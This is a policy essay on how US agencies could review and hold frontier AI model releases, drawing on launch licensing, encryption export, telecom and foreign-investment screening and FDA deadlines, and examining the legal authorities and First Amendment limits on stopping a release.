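This reasoning doesn't apply to an agency that is the only one able to detect the hazard. The others would usually clear the model whether or not it was dangerous, so the specialist learns almost nothing from their approval. Field vetoes have another advantage here, because they make clear which agency's warning counts.

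Sah and Stiglitz offer some reassurance that reviewers will vote honestly. They show that reviewers with common aims do better by following their evidence than by voting against it, provided each one approves more than half of the good projects and less than half of the bad. However, they did not compare following the evidence with ignoring it, which is what agencies are tempted to do here. Agencies also lack common aims. One that expects blame for an attack but no credit for a timely release may object to half of all safe models. If the other four behave as before, giving every agency a veto would then hold up 59 per cent of safe models, while a majority rule would hold up 0.7 per cent.

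### The case for overlap, and its limits

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that some duplication was worth keeping. He described an airliner that landed safely with a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the aircraft. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. Reformers often want to remove duplication. Robert McNamara's budgeting system at the Pentagon, for example, was meant to find cases such as the Navy and the Air Force each building a fighter, and replace them with a single best solution, according to Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022).

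The airliner comparison only partly fits, because an aircraft's spare parts all serve to keep it flying, while a spare reviewer can guard against either error, depending on the decision rule. If release requires the reviewer's consent, the reviewer prevents false clearances but adds false holds. If that consent is enough on its own, it does the reverse. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Heimann started from Landau's ideas to ask how far NASA's organisation contributed to the loss of the space shuttle in 1986. Shuttle managers had to avoid both errors, launching when it was unsafe and grounding a sound vehicle.

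*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a political leader who chooses how many agencies should do a task, when the agencies may want something different from the leader. Using several agencies can help when none of them shares the leader's aims. It helps less if even one agency is already close to those aims, and several agencies can do worse than one if each leaves the work to the others.

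With five independent vetoes, such slacking could raise each agency's miss rate from 30 to almost 79 per cent before the group cleared more dangerous models than one diligent agency would. When only Energy can detect a hazard, the other four vetoes offer no protection against it, so any slacking at Energy directly increases false clearances. Money for testing therefore does more good at the specialist agency than spread evenly across all five.

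The agencies' independence is also easy to overestimate. *When failure is an option* (Downer 2009) argues from aviation that regulators' reliance on redundancy leads them to predict its effects imperfectly. Even with separate tests, the five agencies in the example would probably hire from the same few universities and companies and get the model from the same developer. The figure of 0.24 per cent is best read as a minimum miss rate for five vetoes at those error rates, and the true figure would be higher.

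Developers would bear some of the cost of overlap between agencies. Xiong, Wang and colleagues studied public-private partnerships in China and found that contractors' compliance costs rose with bureaucratic redundancy (*Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*). Building roads or waterworks is very different from releasing software, but a developer that had to answer the same questions from five agencies would face a similar problem.

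Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging the agencies into one would solve much. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed functions from more than 40 agencies after the September 11 attacks, yet disputes over jurisdiction in drug enforcement persisted. A merger may only move disputes between agencies into a single department, where they are harder for outsiders to see. It can also destroy useful competition between agencies. Freeman and Rossi prefer better coordination, and the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, based a recommendation on their study.

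Camacho and Glicksman (2019) stress in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* that coordination and overlap are separate choices. Two agencies can have the same power and never talk, or have quite different powers and work together daily. For frontier models, the arithmetic supports some overlap in testing, little in vetoes, and a good deal of coordination over evidence.

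### Space-launch licensing: one agency that must consult

Commercial space launch is an example of the consultation rule in practice. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, licenses launches by private companies. Since March 10, 2026, one set of rules has covered all of its launch and re-entry licences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations*. The FAA's evaluation has five parts: public safety, national policy, the payload, environmental effects and the company's ability to pay for damage.

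Suppose a company wants to launch a satellite to photograph the Earth, and a foreign investor owns a fifth of the company. The company must talk to the FAA before it applies, partly so that officials can identify unusual problems and alert other agencies. For the policy review, it describes the rocket and the flight path and names any foreign owner with 10 per cent or more. For the payload review, it describes the satellite's function, orbit, hazardous materials and encryption. The FAA usually consults other agencies on both reviews at once, and its guidance lists which agencies it consults on which issues (FAA, 2023).

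| Agency consulted | Subject |
|---|---|
| **Defense; director of national intelligence** | National security |
| **State** | Foreign policy and treaty obligations |
| **NASA** | Effects on NASA's own interests |
| **National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA)** | Privately owned imaging satellites |
| **Federal Communications Commission (FCC)** | Communications satellites and radio frequencies |
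| **Coast Guard** | Flight over navigable waters |
| **Energy, including its nuclear security agency; Nuclear Regulatory Commission** | Nuclear material on board |

Under the statute published by GovInfo, Transportation must consult Defense on national security and State on foreign policy, but the Secretary of Transportation makes the decision. Defense must identify any security interest at stake and notify Transportation.

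If another agency raises a problem serious enough to stop approval, the FAA tells the company in writing. The Defense Department might worry about the foreign stake, for example, if it gave the investor access to sensitive technology. Agencies have also asked whether they can track a satellite once it is in orbit, and whether its encryption will keep intruders from taking control. The company can answer in writing or change its application. If the FAA still refuses, it must give written reasons, and the company can seek further review. None of these steps was available to Anthropic before the Commerce Department's letter of June 12.

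The FAA can't give a payload a favourable decision until the payload has every other licence it needs, and the FAA doesn't rule on matters that the FCC or Commerce regulates. The imaging satellite needs a licence from NOAA, which is part of Commerce, and permission from the FCC to use its radio. Either agency can therefore stop the project over matters in its own field, while Defense and State formally only advise.

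An agency can also have a veto if it controls something the company needs. Varda Space Industries launched a capsule in June 2023 without permission to bring it back. The FAA rejected its re-entry application that September, and the Air Force separately refused use of its landing range in Utah. The capsule landed there in February 2024, after both had agreed. Similarly, if the lead agency needed the NSA's classified test before it could clear a model, the NSA could hold up the model by not finishing the test.

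Defense's advice probably carries more weight than the law gives it. The FAA's guidance acknowledges that the criteria for policy and payload approvals "are not detailed", and a transport secretary would find it awkward to reject the Pentagon's judgment that a launch threatens national security. The guidance requires the FAA to give an applicant reasons for a refusal, but does not mention giving reasons to Defense or State when the FAA overrules them.

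The launch system suits rockets because the main danger is that a rocket or its debris will hit someone, and the FAA has its own engineers to judge that risk. Most of the other agencies answer narrower questions. In AI review, expertise on the most serious dangers lies largely outside Commerce, at the NSA and the Department of Energy. A lead agency that only had to consult them could overrule the people who understood the problem best. For those dangers, the better model is how the launch system treats the FCC and NOAA, whose licences the FAA can't waive.

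Two of the FAA's practices would transfer more easily to AI review. A satellite's owner can ask for a payload review before anyone applies for a launch licence, and the FAA can review a whole class of payloads at once. An AI developer could similarly ask for an early ruling on one hazard, or on a class of minor updates.

### Who should have to prove what

Launch rules also split the burden of proof between the FAA and the applicant. *Policy review and approval*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the FAA to approve a launch on policy grounds unless it determines that the launch would jeopardise national security, foreign policy or international obligations. In the payload review, by the FAA's account, the applicant must show that there is no such danger and no threat to public safety. Both standards can therefore apply to one satellite in the same application.

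The burden matters when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose an agency's tests give these results:

| Test result | Per 100 safe models | Per 100 dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarming** | 5 | 70 |
| **Inconclusive** | 15 | 20 |
| **Reassuring** | 80 | 10 |

If the government has to prove that a model is dangerous, models with inconclusive results are released, and the agency wrongly holds 5 per cent of safe models and wrongly clears 30 per cent of dangerous ones, as before. Requiring the developer to prove safety keeps the inconclusive cases on hold, which raises false holds to 20 per cent of safe models and cuts false clearances to 10 per cent of dangerous ones. When 5 per cent of models are dangerous, putting the burden on the developer is better only if a false clearance is at least 14 times as bad as a false hold.

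Belfield would put the burden of proof on developers even before training. A company would submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the planned training run is acceptably safe, much as nuclear plant operators do. Belfield also compares approving a training run to approving a rocket launch, where regulators must be satisfied that the risks are low. The comparison fits the FAA's payload review better than its policy review, in which the agency needs a reason to refuse.

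It makes sense to ask the developer to show how the model did on a specified set of tests, how its safeguards held up under attack and how well the weights are protected, because the developer already has most of that information. It can't prove that a general-purpose model is harmless, since nobody can test every possible request. Only the government knows what hostile states are planning and what its classified tests found, so an agency that objects on those grounds should have to make the case. The burden on the developer should be heavier for downloadable weights, because nobody can correct a mistaken clearance after release.

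### Signatures and written reasons

In export licensing, a Senate-confirmed official has to sign a department's first appeal. A similar rule for objections to a model would discourage weak objections but also stop some good ones. Suppose it halved each agency's wrongful objections and suppressed a tenth of the correct ones. If five equal agencies each had a veto, false holds would fall from 22.6 to 11.9 per cent. False clearances would rise from 0.24 to 0.69 per cent, an increase many officials would accept.

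The trade-off is worse for a hazard that only one agency can detect. With a field veto, the specialist's false clearances would rise from 30 to 37 per cent, while false holds would fall from 5 to 2.5 per cent. A senior official may also know less about the test than the person who ran it. To limit the damage, the rules could let the agency's technical head impose a short hold and require a Senate-confirmed official to confirm anything longer.

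Requiring written reasons is a better trade-off. An agency that objects should name the hazard, cite the evidence in the shared record and state what change would remove the concern. This takes some time, but an agency that can't describe its evidence even to cleared colleagues probably shouldn't be able to block a release.

Anyone who overrules an objection should have to write reasons too. If only objectors have to, the procedure favours release. The dam-licensing rule is a good precedent, since the energy commission has to publish findings when it rejects a wildlife agency's recommendation. Under a similar rule for AI models, an NSA objection about hacking would stand unless a named higher official explained in writing why it was wrong. An objection from outside an agency's field would get a written answer but wouldn't block release. The official who cleared a model would also have to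 sign the decision, which nobody did publicly for GPT-5.6.

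## Time limits and what happens when they expire

An agency can also stop a release without objecting to it, by never finishing its review. Governments set time limits to prevent this, but a 30-day limit does little unless the rules also specify when the count starts, which days don't count, who can extend the limit, and what the applicant may do if nobody has answered when it expires. This last rule is the default at expiry. When the limit expires, an encryption exporter may ship, a telecom applicant has to keep waiting, and the parties to a foreign purchase often start again from day 1.

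### Encryption exports: no answer means yes

Until the mid-1990s, the United States licensed most encryption products as munitions. The State Department issued the licences and the NSA did the technical review. The NSA reads foreign communications, so it had an interest in preventing foreigners from getting codes it couldn't break. In 1992 the software industry won faster review for mass-market programs, but only for those with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a researcher in France found such a key in eight days. American companies complained that foreign rivals sold stronger products, and programmers challenged the controls in court. President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control list in late 1996. From January 2000, companies could sell products with keys of any length to most foreign customers after a one-time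 technical review.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's current rule, *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, a company that has built a tool for security firms to test their clients' defences by breaking into their networks files a request with a detailed technical questionnaire. If the bureau has not refused within 30 days of registering the complete request, the company may sell the tool to non-government customers in most of the world. It may sell to customers in listed countries, most of them allies, from the day it files.

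The NSA's part is easy to miss because the rule provides that an "Encryption Request Coordinator" at Fort Meade, Maryland, will review every request, without mentioning that Fort Meade is the NSA's headquarters. Bureau of Industry and Security instructions archived in 2004 told companies to send the coordinator a full copy by express mail or risk a delay. The two agencies could therefore review a request at the same time.

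The bureau can pause the 30-day count by placing a request on "hold without action" to get more information, or for any other reason necessary to classify the product accurately. It can also ask questions after the 30 days are up. A company that doesn't answer within 14 days, or 28 if the bureau agrees to an extension, can lose its permission to export the product.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) also replaced the 30-day wait with immediate authorisation for less sensitive products. Patches and name changes don't need a new request unless they change how the encryption works. Release by default is fairly safe for encryption products because strong encryption is already sold around the world, so one more product rarely adds much danger.

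### Team Telecom: the wait before the clock starts

Team Telecom, which advises the FCC on applicants with foreign owners, had no time limit before 2020. LexBlog reports that it took an average of 250 days to clear an application, three or four times as long as the FCC needed for applications that skipped this review. In the best-known case, China Mobile's application for a licence, the executive branch took seven years to recommend that the FCC deny it, according to Nextgov's *Executive Order Lays Out Timelines for National Security Reviews* (2020).

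In April 2020, an order by President Trump gave the committee 120 days for a first review. Under the FCC rule published by GovInfo, the committee can take another 90 days if it finds that standard conditions won't deal with the risk. The 120 days begin only when the committee's chair decides that the applicant has answered the committee's questions completely. The law firm HWG (2020) warned at once that the deadlines could prove meaningless, because the order did not limit how long the committee could keep asking questions.

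That warning was partly right. Plotinsky (2023), in *How Team Telecom Can Conduct Faster Reviews in No-Risk Cases*, wrote that a "120-day" review often took six to eight months in practice, although the committee seldom used the extra 90 days. Plotinsky had run the Justice Department office that handles these cases and helped draft the order. Six to eight months is about 180 to 240 days, so an ordinary case spent roughly 60 to 120 days in review before the 120-day clock started. The gain over the old average of 250 days is small, though the comparison is rough because Plotinsky gave a practitioner's estimate and the old average included some extremely long cases.

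Part of the trouble was that the committee wrote its first questions only after the FCC had referred an application. National Law Review's *Team Telecom Streamlining Procedures Take Effect* (2024) describes a new procedure in which applicants answer standard questions at the outset. CFIUS avoids the problem by limiting how long it can take to start its review clock. It normally has 10 business days to comment on a draft notice and 10 more to accept the final one. In 2025 these steps took an average of 5.4 and 3.4 business days, excluding the government shutdown.

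The applicant gains little when the 120 days expire, because the FCC will not act until it has the committee's recommendation. Broadband Breakfast's *Team Telecom Probes T-Mobile’s $2B Oak Hill Fiber Deal* (2026) reported that in August 2026 a joint venture between T-Mobile and the investment firm Oak Hill Capital was waiting for such a recommendation on its purchase of two fibre networks. Delay matters less for this purchase than it would for a frontier model, because the networks will be worth about as much in the spring.

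### Foreign investment: filing again

When CFIUS can't finish a full case in the 90 days it has, the parties ask to withdraw their notice and file it again, which starts another 90 days. A deal refiled twice can therefore take 270 days. Plotinsky gives the example of a Chinese company's purchase of F-Star Therapeutics, which the parties refiled twice before it cleared in March 2023.

CFIUS opened 114 investigations into notices filed in 2025, and 58 of them, about half, ended in a withdrawal. It approved 61 withdrawals in total. The parties filed again in 51 of those cases and abandoned the deal in 10. The law firm Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* puts the share of notices withdrawn and refiled at 25 per cent in 2025, up from 20 per cent in 2024 and 18 per cent in 2023. The 2025 share is high, but only slightly above the 23 per cent in 2021 by Plotinsky's count.

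The committee used its formal 15-day extension only eight times in 2025. Refiling was more than six times as common. Parties refile voluntarily, but the alternative may be a referral to the president. Refiling also makes reviews look shorter in the official tables, which count notices, so a deal that took 180 days can appear as two notices of 90 days each.

A short declaration can also end without an answer, which lawyers call the "CFIUS shrug". That happened to 11 of 140 declarations in 2025. The parties may then complete the deal, but they bear the risk that the committee can still reopen it.

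| | Encryption review | Team Telecom | CFIUS notice | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | Bureau registers a complete request | Chair finds the answers complete | Committee accepts the notice | Counted back from the planned release to partners |
| **Pauses** | "Hold without action" | Applicant fails to answer questions | Lapse in government funding | None stated |
| **Extra time** | No fixed extension | 90 days | 15 days, or a new count after refiling | None stated |
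| **At expiry** | Company may export | FCC keeps waiting | Committee clears the deal or refers it to the president | Not stated |

In all three older screens, officials get extra time when they aren't ready by the deadline. A designer who wants a firm limit for model reviews should therefore expect pressure for extra time and provide an open way to get it, because agencies will probably find a hidden way if there isn't one.

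### Deadlines and drug safety

Officials who can't extend a deadline may make worse decisions to meet it. The best-known evidence comes from drug reviews at the FDA. A 1992 law let the agency charge drug companies fees. In return, the FDA accepted targets for finishing its reviews, at first 12 months for an ordinary drug and 6 for a priority one. Missing a target did not mean the drug was automatically approved, but the FDA had good reason to finish on time because Congress had to renew the fees every five years.

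Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, looking for serious later problems, including withdrawal for safety reasons and a new "black box" warning, the strongest the agency requires on a label. They initially reported such problems for 14 per cent of the near-deadline drugs and 3 per cent of the others.

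The FDA objected that the data contained errors. Daniel Carpenter replied in a memo that his team had left out "four or five" black box warnings, but that the FDA had missed many too. He also put the raw data online. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of the 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline, 15 per cent later had severe problems, compared with 5 per cent of the 226 others.

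Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If the near-deadline drugs had done as well as the rest, about 4 of them would have had problems, so the study's finding depends on roughly 9 extra drugs. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference of 10 percentage points runs from about 2 to 18. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but its size is very uncertain. It also depends heavily on how a few disputed warnings are classified, since reclassifying four of the 13 drugs would cut the near-deadline rate from 15 to 10 per cent.

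Besides chance, another rival explanation is that reviewers may need all the available time for drugs that are harder to judge, and these drugs might cause more problems no matter when the FDA approved them. In a 2012 follow-up, Carpenter and three other colleagues again linked time pressure to later safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli responded in *Time Enough for Safety* that the follow-up omitted obvious confounding variables and contained several clear errors. Clark Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so neither side is entirely detached.

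The studies justify a precaution, but they do not show that deadlines make reviews unsafe. A model review would have much less room for delay than a drug review. A week lost to a broken computer is 23 per cent of a 30-day limit but 2 per cent of a 12-month one. One inexpensive precaution would be to keep testing any model that the agencies cleared in the last few days before the deadline, while the developer can still tighten its safeguards.

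### Five agencies and forty models

A review takes much longer if the agencies work one after another than if they work at the same time. If five agencies need 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 days, the review takes 100 days in sequence but 30 in parallel, when only the slowest agency determines the length. Parallel review requires the developer to give every agency access on the first day, much as encryption exporters sent their papers to the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department at the same time.

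One slow agency can still leave the overall review unfinished at the deadline. If each of the five agencies has a 90 per cent chance of finishing on time, and their delays are independent, all five would finish on time for about 59 per cent of models (0.9^5). Raising that to 90 per cent would require each agency to finish on time for about 98 per cent of models.

Some steps have to happen in sequence whatever the agencies do. If testers find a way around the safeguards on day 20, and the developer needs a week to fix it and the retest takes ten days, the review ends on day 37. Thirty days may be enough to find a problem but not to fix it and check the fix.

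The number of models under review at once equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each review takes (Little's law). Forty models a year at 30 days each would mean about 3.3 under review at once (40 × 30/365). CAISSI's 2026 budget could pay for a staff of 28 to 43, or about 8 to 13 people per model if all of them worked only on reviews.

Four testing teams would be too few to handle an average of 3.3 models at a time, because models arrive unevenly and a fifth has to wait when four are already under review. If models arrive at random and each occupies a team for exactly 30 days, the average wait for one of four teams is about two weeks. With six teams, it falls to about a day. Real waits would be longer if rival developers released models close together, as they often do. A government with only four teams would therefore miss many deadlines even if every tester worked on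 schedule, and it would be tempted to delay the official start of reviews, as Team Telecom did.

### The 30 days in Executive Order 14409

The older limits start at filing, whereas the June order's 30 days are counted back from the planned release to trusted partners. The text in the Federal Register sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that submitted a model three days before the planned date would comply with the wording.

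Read literally, the order also allows release by default, because section 3 doesn't let any official postpone the developer's release date. In practice, however, OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back from the public until officials were satisfied. De Mooy concluded from that case that nothing defined when the review period starts, what justifies extending it or what happens when it expires. The unpublished August framework may define these.

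In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advised developers to consider building the full 30 days into their release schedules, and customers to expect possible delays. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary frameworks tend to become standards that companies feel bound to follow.

Thirty days is a long time relative to the pace of frontier AI releases. Anthropic released Fable 5 about two months after it announced Mythos. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on November 12, 2025 and GPT-5.2 on December 11, 29 days later. If each had undergone a full 30-day review, GPT-5.2 would have entered review before GPT-5.1 came out.

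The harm from a delay depends on whether other developers also have to wait. If every developer's models come out 30 days late, each model still leads the market for as long as before, but the public gets it a month later. If only one developer has to wait, the delay uses up half the lead of a model that would otherwise stay ahead of its rivals for about two months. An uneven review therefore harms competition more than a uniformly slow one. Hospitals and banks also lose a month in which a better model could have found their security flaws, unless they are among the trusted partners.

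The older screens suggest rules that would fit the order's 30 days. The count could start when the developer delivers a working model and answers a published set of questions. CAISSI would have three days to report anything missing. The count would stop only while the developer owed an answer or was changing the model. One 15-day extension would cover a fix and a retest, and a named official would have to sign the extension and give the reason.

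### Release or hold on day 31

De Mooy wants a maximum review period, after which the developer can release the model unless an official invokes a specific legal authority to hold it back and states the basis. This puts the burden of delay on the agencies, which control their own staffing, and stops them from blocking a model by doing nothing. If models were instead held by default when time ran out, the burden would fall on the developer, and no official would have to sign a refusal.

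Release by default also has a drawback, which is greatest when only one agency can recognise a hazard. In the earlier example, the Department of Energy caught 70 per cent of models with dangerous nuclear knowledge. If it also misses the deadline for one model in ten, it catches only 0.9 × 0.7 = 63 per cent in time, and false clearances rise from 30 to 37 per cent. Developers might also file late or overwhelm the testers with documents, and an agency that hadn't finished might object to be safe. A good rule on complete filings would solve much of the first problem, and requiring agencies to give reasons for their objections would discourage the second.

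The harm from a mistaken release depends on whether anyone can reverse it. Suppose the review needs another 20 days after the deadline to reach the right answer. Holding a safe model does society one unit of harm a day, and a dangerous model in use does 19. The developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, so a mistaken release and a mistaken hold both last 20 days. Holding is better only if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1/(1 + 19), or 5 per cent.

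Suppose the developer publishes the weights, and a dangerous model does harm for 1,000 days, until defences are in place. Holding the weights is better if the chance of danger is above 20/(20 + 19 × 1,000), about 0.1 per cent. If the unfinished tests leave a 3 per cent chance of danger, the government should allow the hosted release but hold the weights.

These calculations understate the risk of hosted models, because shutting off a model doesn't undo what people have already done with it. Attackers who used a model to break into a hospital keep the stolen records, and a pathogen recipe stays useful after the account is closed. For hazards like these, the case for delaying the release of a hosted model is closer to the case for delaying the release of weights.

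The calculation also supports keeping the hold short. If the review of the weights needed another 200 days instead of 20, the threshold would rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and any further delay would raise it more. Hold by default is therefore much easier to defend if there is a second deadline. For downloadable weights, the hold could continue after day 30 but lapse 30 days later unless a senior official renewed it in writing, with a new reason each time.

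In the meantime the developer could offer the same model over the internet, with logging and safeguards, if the hazard allowed it. The public would get most of the benefit, the testers would learn from real use, and the developer could still publish the weights later. But an official who wanted to delay the release of the weights on day 31 would need a legal power that section 3 of the June order doesn't provide.

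## Legal power to stop a release, and the right to contest it

The power to stop a release would have to come from another statute, and the agencies with the most useful statutes mostly can't judge a model. The NSA can measure how well a model hacks but can't order a company to keep it off the market. The Bureau of Industry and Security can stop a product within a day, but its head told Congress that assessing models was another office's job. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) finds similar gaps at CISA, which has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and at Treasury, which knows the threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI risks in general. Commerce comes closest to having both the legal power and the expertise, since it houses the Bureau of Industry and Security and the government's model-testing centre,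 but no public rule makes the bureau consult the centre before it acts.

### Four laws and their limits

| Law | Who holds the power | What it covers | Can it stop a release to Americans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Export Control Reform Act** | Commerce | Sending technology abroad or releasing it to foreigners | Not directly |
| **International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA)** | President, usually through Treasury | Dealings with a foreign interest, in a declared emergency | Probably not |
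| **Defense Production Act** | President, who delegates it to departments | Defence contracts, supplies and information about industry | No clear power |
| **Homeland Security Act** | Homeland Security, mainly through CISA | Help with cyber incidents; orders to federal agencies | No |

The Export Control Reform Act is the strongest of these, because Commerce can require a licence immediately and wilful violations are crimes. But it gives Commerce no authority to keep a model from American citizens and permanent residents. It is also weak for downloadable weights, where a mistaken release does the most harm. The export rules generally exempt freely available technology and software, so a developer that posted its weights online could claim this exemption. Commerce closed a similar gap for 3D-printed guns in 2020 with a rule for the files that printers use, but it has no such rule for weights.

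The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, after declaring a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. Treasury's sanctions office has already used the Act to bar some cloud services to Russia, so the office has a better precedent than Commerce for cutting off remote access. But the Act protects "informational materials", such as books and films. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one of Anthropic's customers argued in court that this protection covers Fable and its output. A tool that American criminals might use against American hospitals would also be hard to describe as a foreign threat.

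Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to make industry supply what the country needed for its defence. Title I lets the president prioritise defence contracts and allocate materials, but the president can control civilian distribution of a material only if it is scarce and essential to defence. A model that its developer can copy at will is hard to call scarce. Title III offers loans and grants to producers, and Title VII includes a power to gather information. Biden relied on the Act in 2023 to make developers report on their tests, but Ball and Frazier argue that even forcing a developer to hand over a model fits none of these powers neatly. They also reject the Communications Act of 1934 as a basis because it would have to be read too broadly. CFIUS's power to block purchases also comes from the Defense Production Act, but it applies only to foreign investment.

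The Homeland Security Act mostly lets CISA help potential victims, for example through the emergency fund in Ball and Frazier's proposal, and leaves the developer free to release its model. A House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

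### From a rule about foreigners to a worldwide shutdown

Since none of these laws plainly allows officials to withdraw a model from Americans, the June directive against Anthropic did so indirectly. It worked in five steps:

1. Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular activity. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. Commerce had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.
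2. The letter required a licence both for sending the models abroad and for releasing them to a "foreign person" in the United States. Export lawyers call the second a deemed export, because the rules treat it as a shipment to that person's home country.
3. A foreign person is, with a few exceptions, anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. A student in Ohio could count.
4. Anthropic took the order to cover any use of the models, including sending them a question over the internet.
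5. Breaking the order carried criminal and civil penalties. The company could apply for licences through Commerce's online portal, but not for a worldwide customer base in one evening. Unable to sort its users by nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

According to Cyber Security News, the letter cited two legal provisions, including a rule against helping foreign military intelligence. The Harvard Law Review essay calls that rule an odd choice because it concerns a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the letter covered every foreign national. The order even cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time.

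The other provision fits better. It allows interim controls on emerging technology, and the statute expressly mentions informing a company that it needs a licence. However, it applies to technologies that several departments have identified together, in a process that includes public comment. Kessler testified that the directive had not gone through interagency review, so it is unclear whether the departments had identified the models this way.

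The harder legal problem is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three things that Commerce might be controlling:

- **The weights** fit the export rules best, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees and not ordinary users.
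- **Some of the output** might qualify, because the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include hacking tools. That would justify blocking dangerous answers. It would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop them.
- **Access to the running model** is the broadest reading and the most doubtful. Export controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet.

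Commerce's rules are hard to reconcile with the broadest reading. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that such copying is no easier to call a release than reverse engineering object code.

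Congress seems to have doubted the broad reading too. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already applied, although legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the best case for the government, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that if a jailbreak might give foreigners a dangerous capability, officials should stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. That is a good reason to act quickly, but it doesn't settle whether the statute covers access.

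### When code counts as speech

A clearer statute would solve that problem, but if releasing a model is speech, the First Amendment limits what even Congress can authorise. The main precedents come from encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, for which the State Department required an arms-export licence. A district court ruled for Bernstein in 1996. In 1999 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit agreed, because cryptographers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to explain ideas to one another. The appeals court later withdrew its opinion, so it is not binding precedent.

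Two other appeals courts then disagreed about how much protection code should receive. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that all source code is protected, comparing it to a musical score that only musicians can read. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on posting it, because the ban was aimed at what the program did.

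In February 2026 the Third Circuit took a narrower view in a case about files for 3D-printed guns. It held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that judges must look at the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. In August the files' publisher, Defense Distributed, asked the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict with *Junger* (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

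A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads, so under the Third Circuit's approach they look functional. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing weights to object code. They read *Bernstein* as refusing to protect object code, but the Ninth Circuit left that question open. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model. The text is the bigger difficulty for a licensing system because, even if weights aren't speech, blocking a model stops people from writing with it and reading its answers.

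### Prior restraint and licensing

A government order that stops speech in advance is a prior restraint, and courts presume that it is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not shown a grave enough danger. In 1979 a federal judge made a rare exception and barred *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

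The same Act might let the Justice Department ask a court to stop the release of a model that reveals weapon designs. If so, the Department of Energy, the expert agency on nuclear secrets, could turn to an existing legal remedy. There is no equivalent remedy for hacking or biology.

Courts accept licensing more readily than outright bans. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a prompt decision and access to a court, and put the burden of proof on the censor. Other cases add that the standards must be clear. If Executive Order 14409 became mandatory and these rules applied, its secret threshold would be an obvious weakness. A requirement that developers prove their models safe, which Belfield and others favour, would be another, because *Freedman* puts the burden on the government. A licensing system that does not depend on the content of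 speech needs fewer safeguards, but it still needs adequate standards and effective court review.

A court may examine the rule more or less strictly depending on the hazard. A judge might apply strict scrutiny to a test of whether a model will explain how to grow a pathogen, because that test concerns the information the model gives people. The government would then need a compelling reason and could restrict no more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny may be less likely for a test of whether a model can break into a network on its own, which measures something close to conduct.

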